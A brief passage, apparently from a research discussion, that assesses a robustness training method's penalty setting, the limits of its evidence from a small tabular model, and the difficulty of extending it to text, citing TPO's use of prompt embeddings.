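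The best γ was 0.0001, which makes the penalty for moving an example very small. The number and size of the gradient steps probably limited the changes more than the penalty did, so it is hard to say which shifts the trained model can withstand. The evidence also comes from a small network trained on a single dataset of numbers and categories. The method is harder to apply to text, because you can't change a sentence by an arbitrarily small amount as you can a number. Jian and Yang's *TPO* avoids this problem by altering the numerical representations of prompts.
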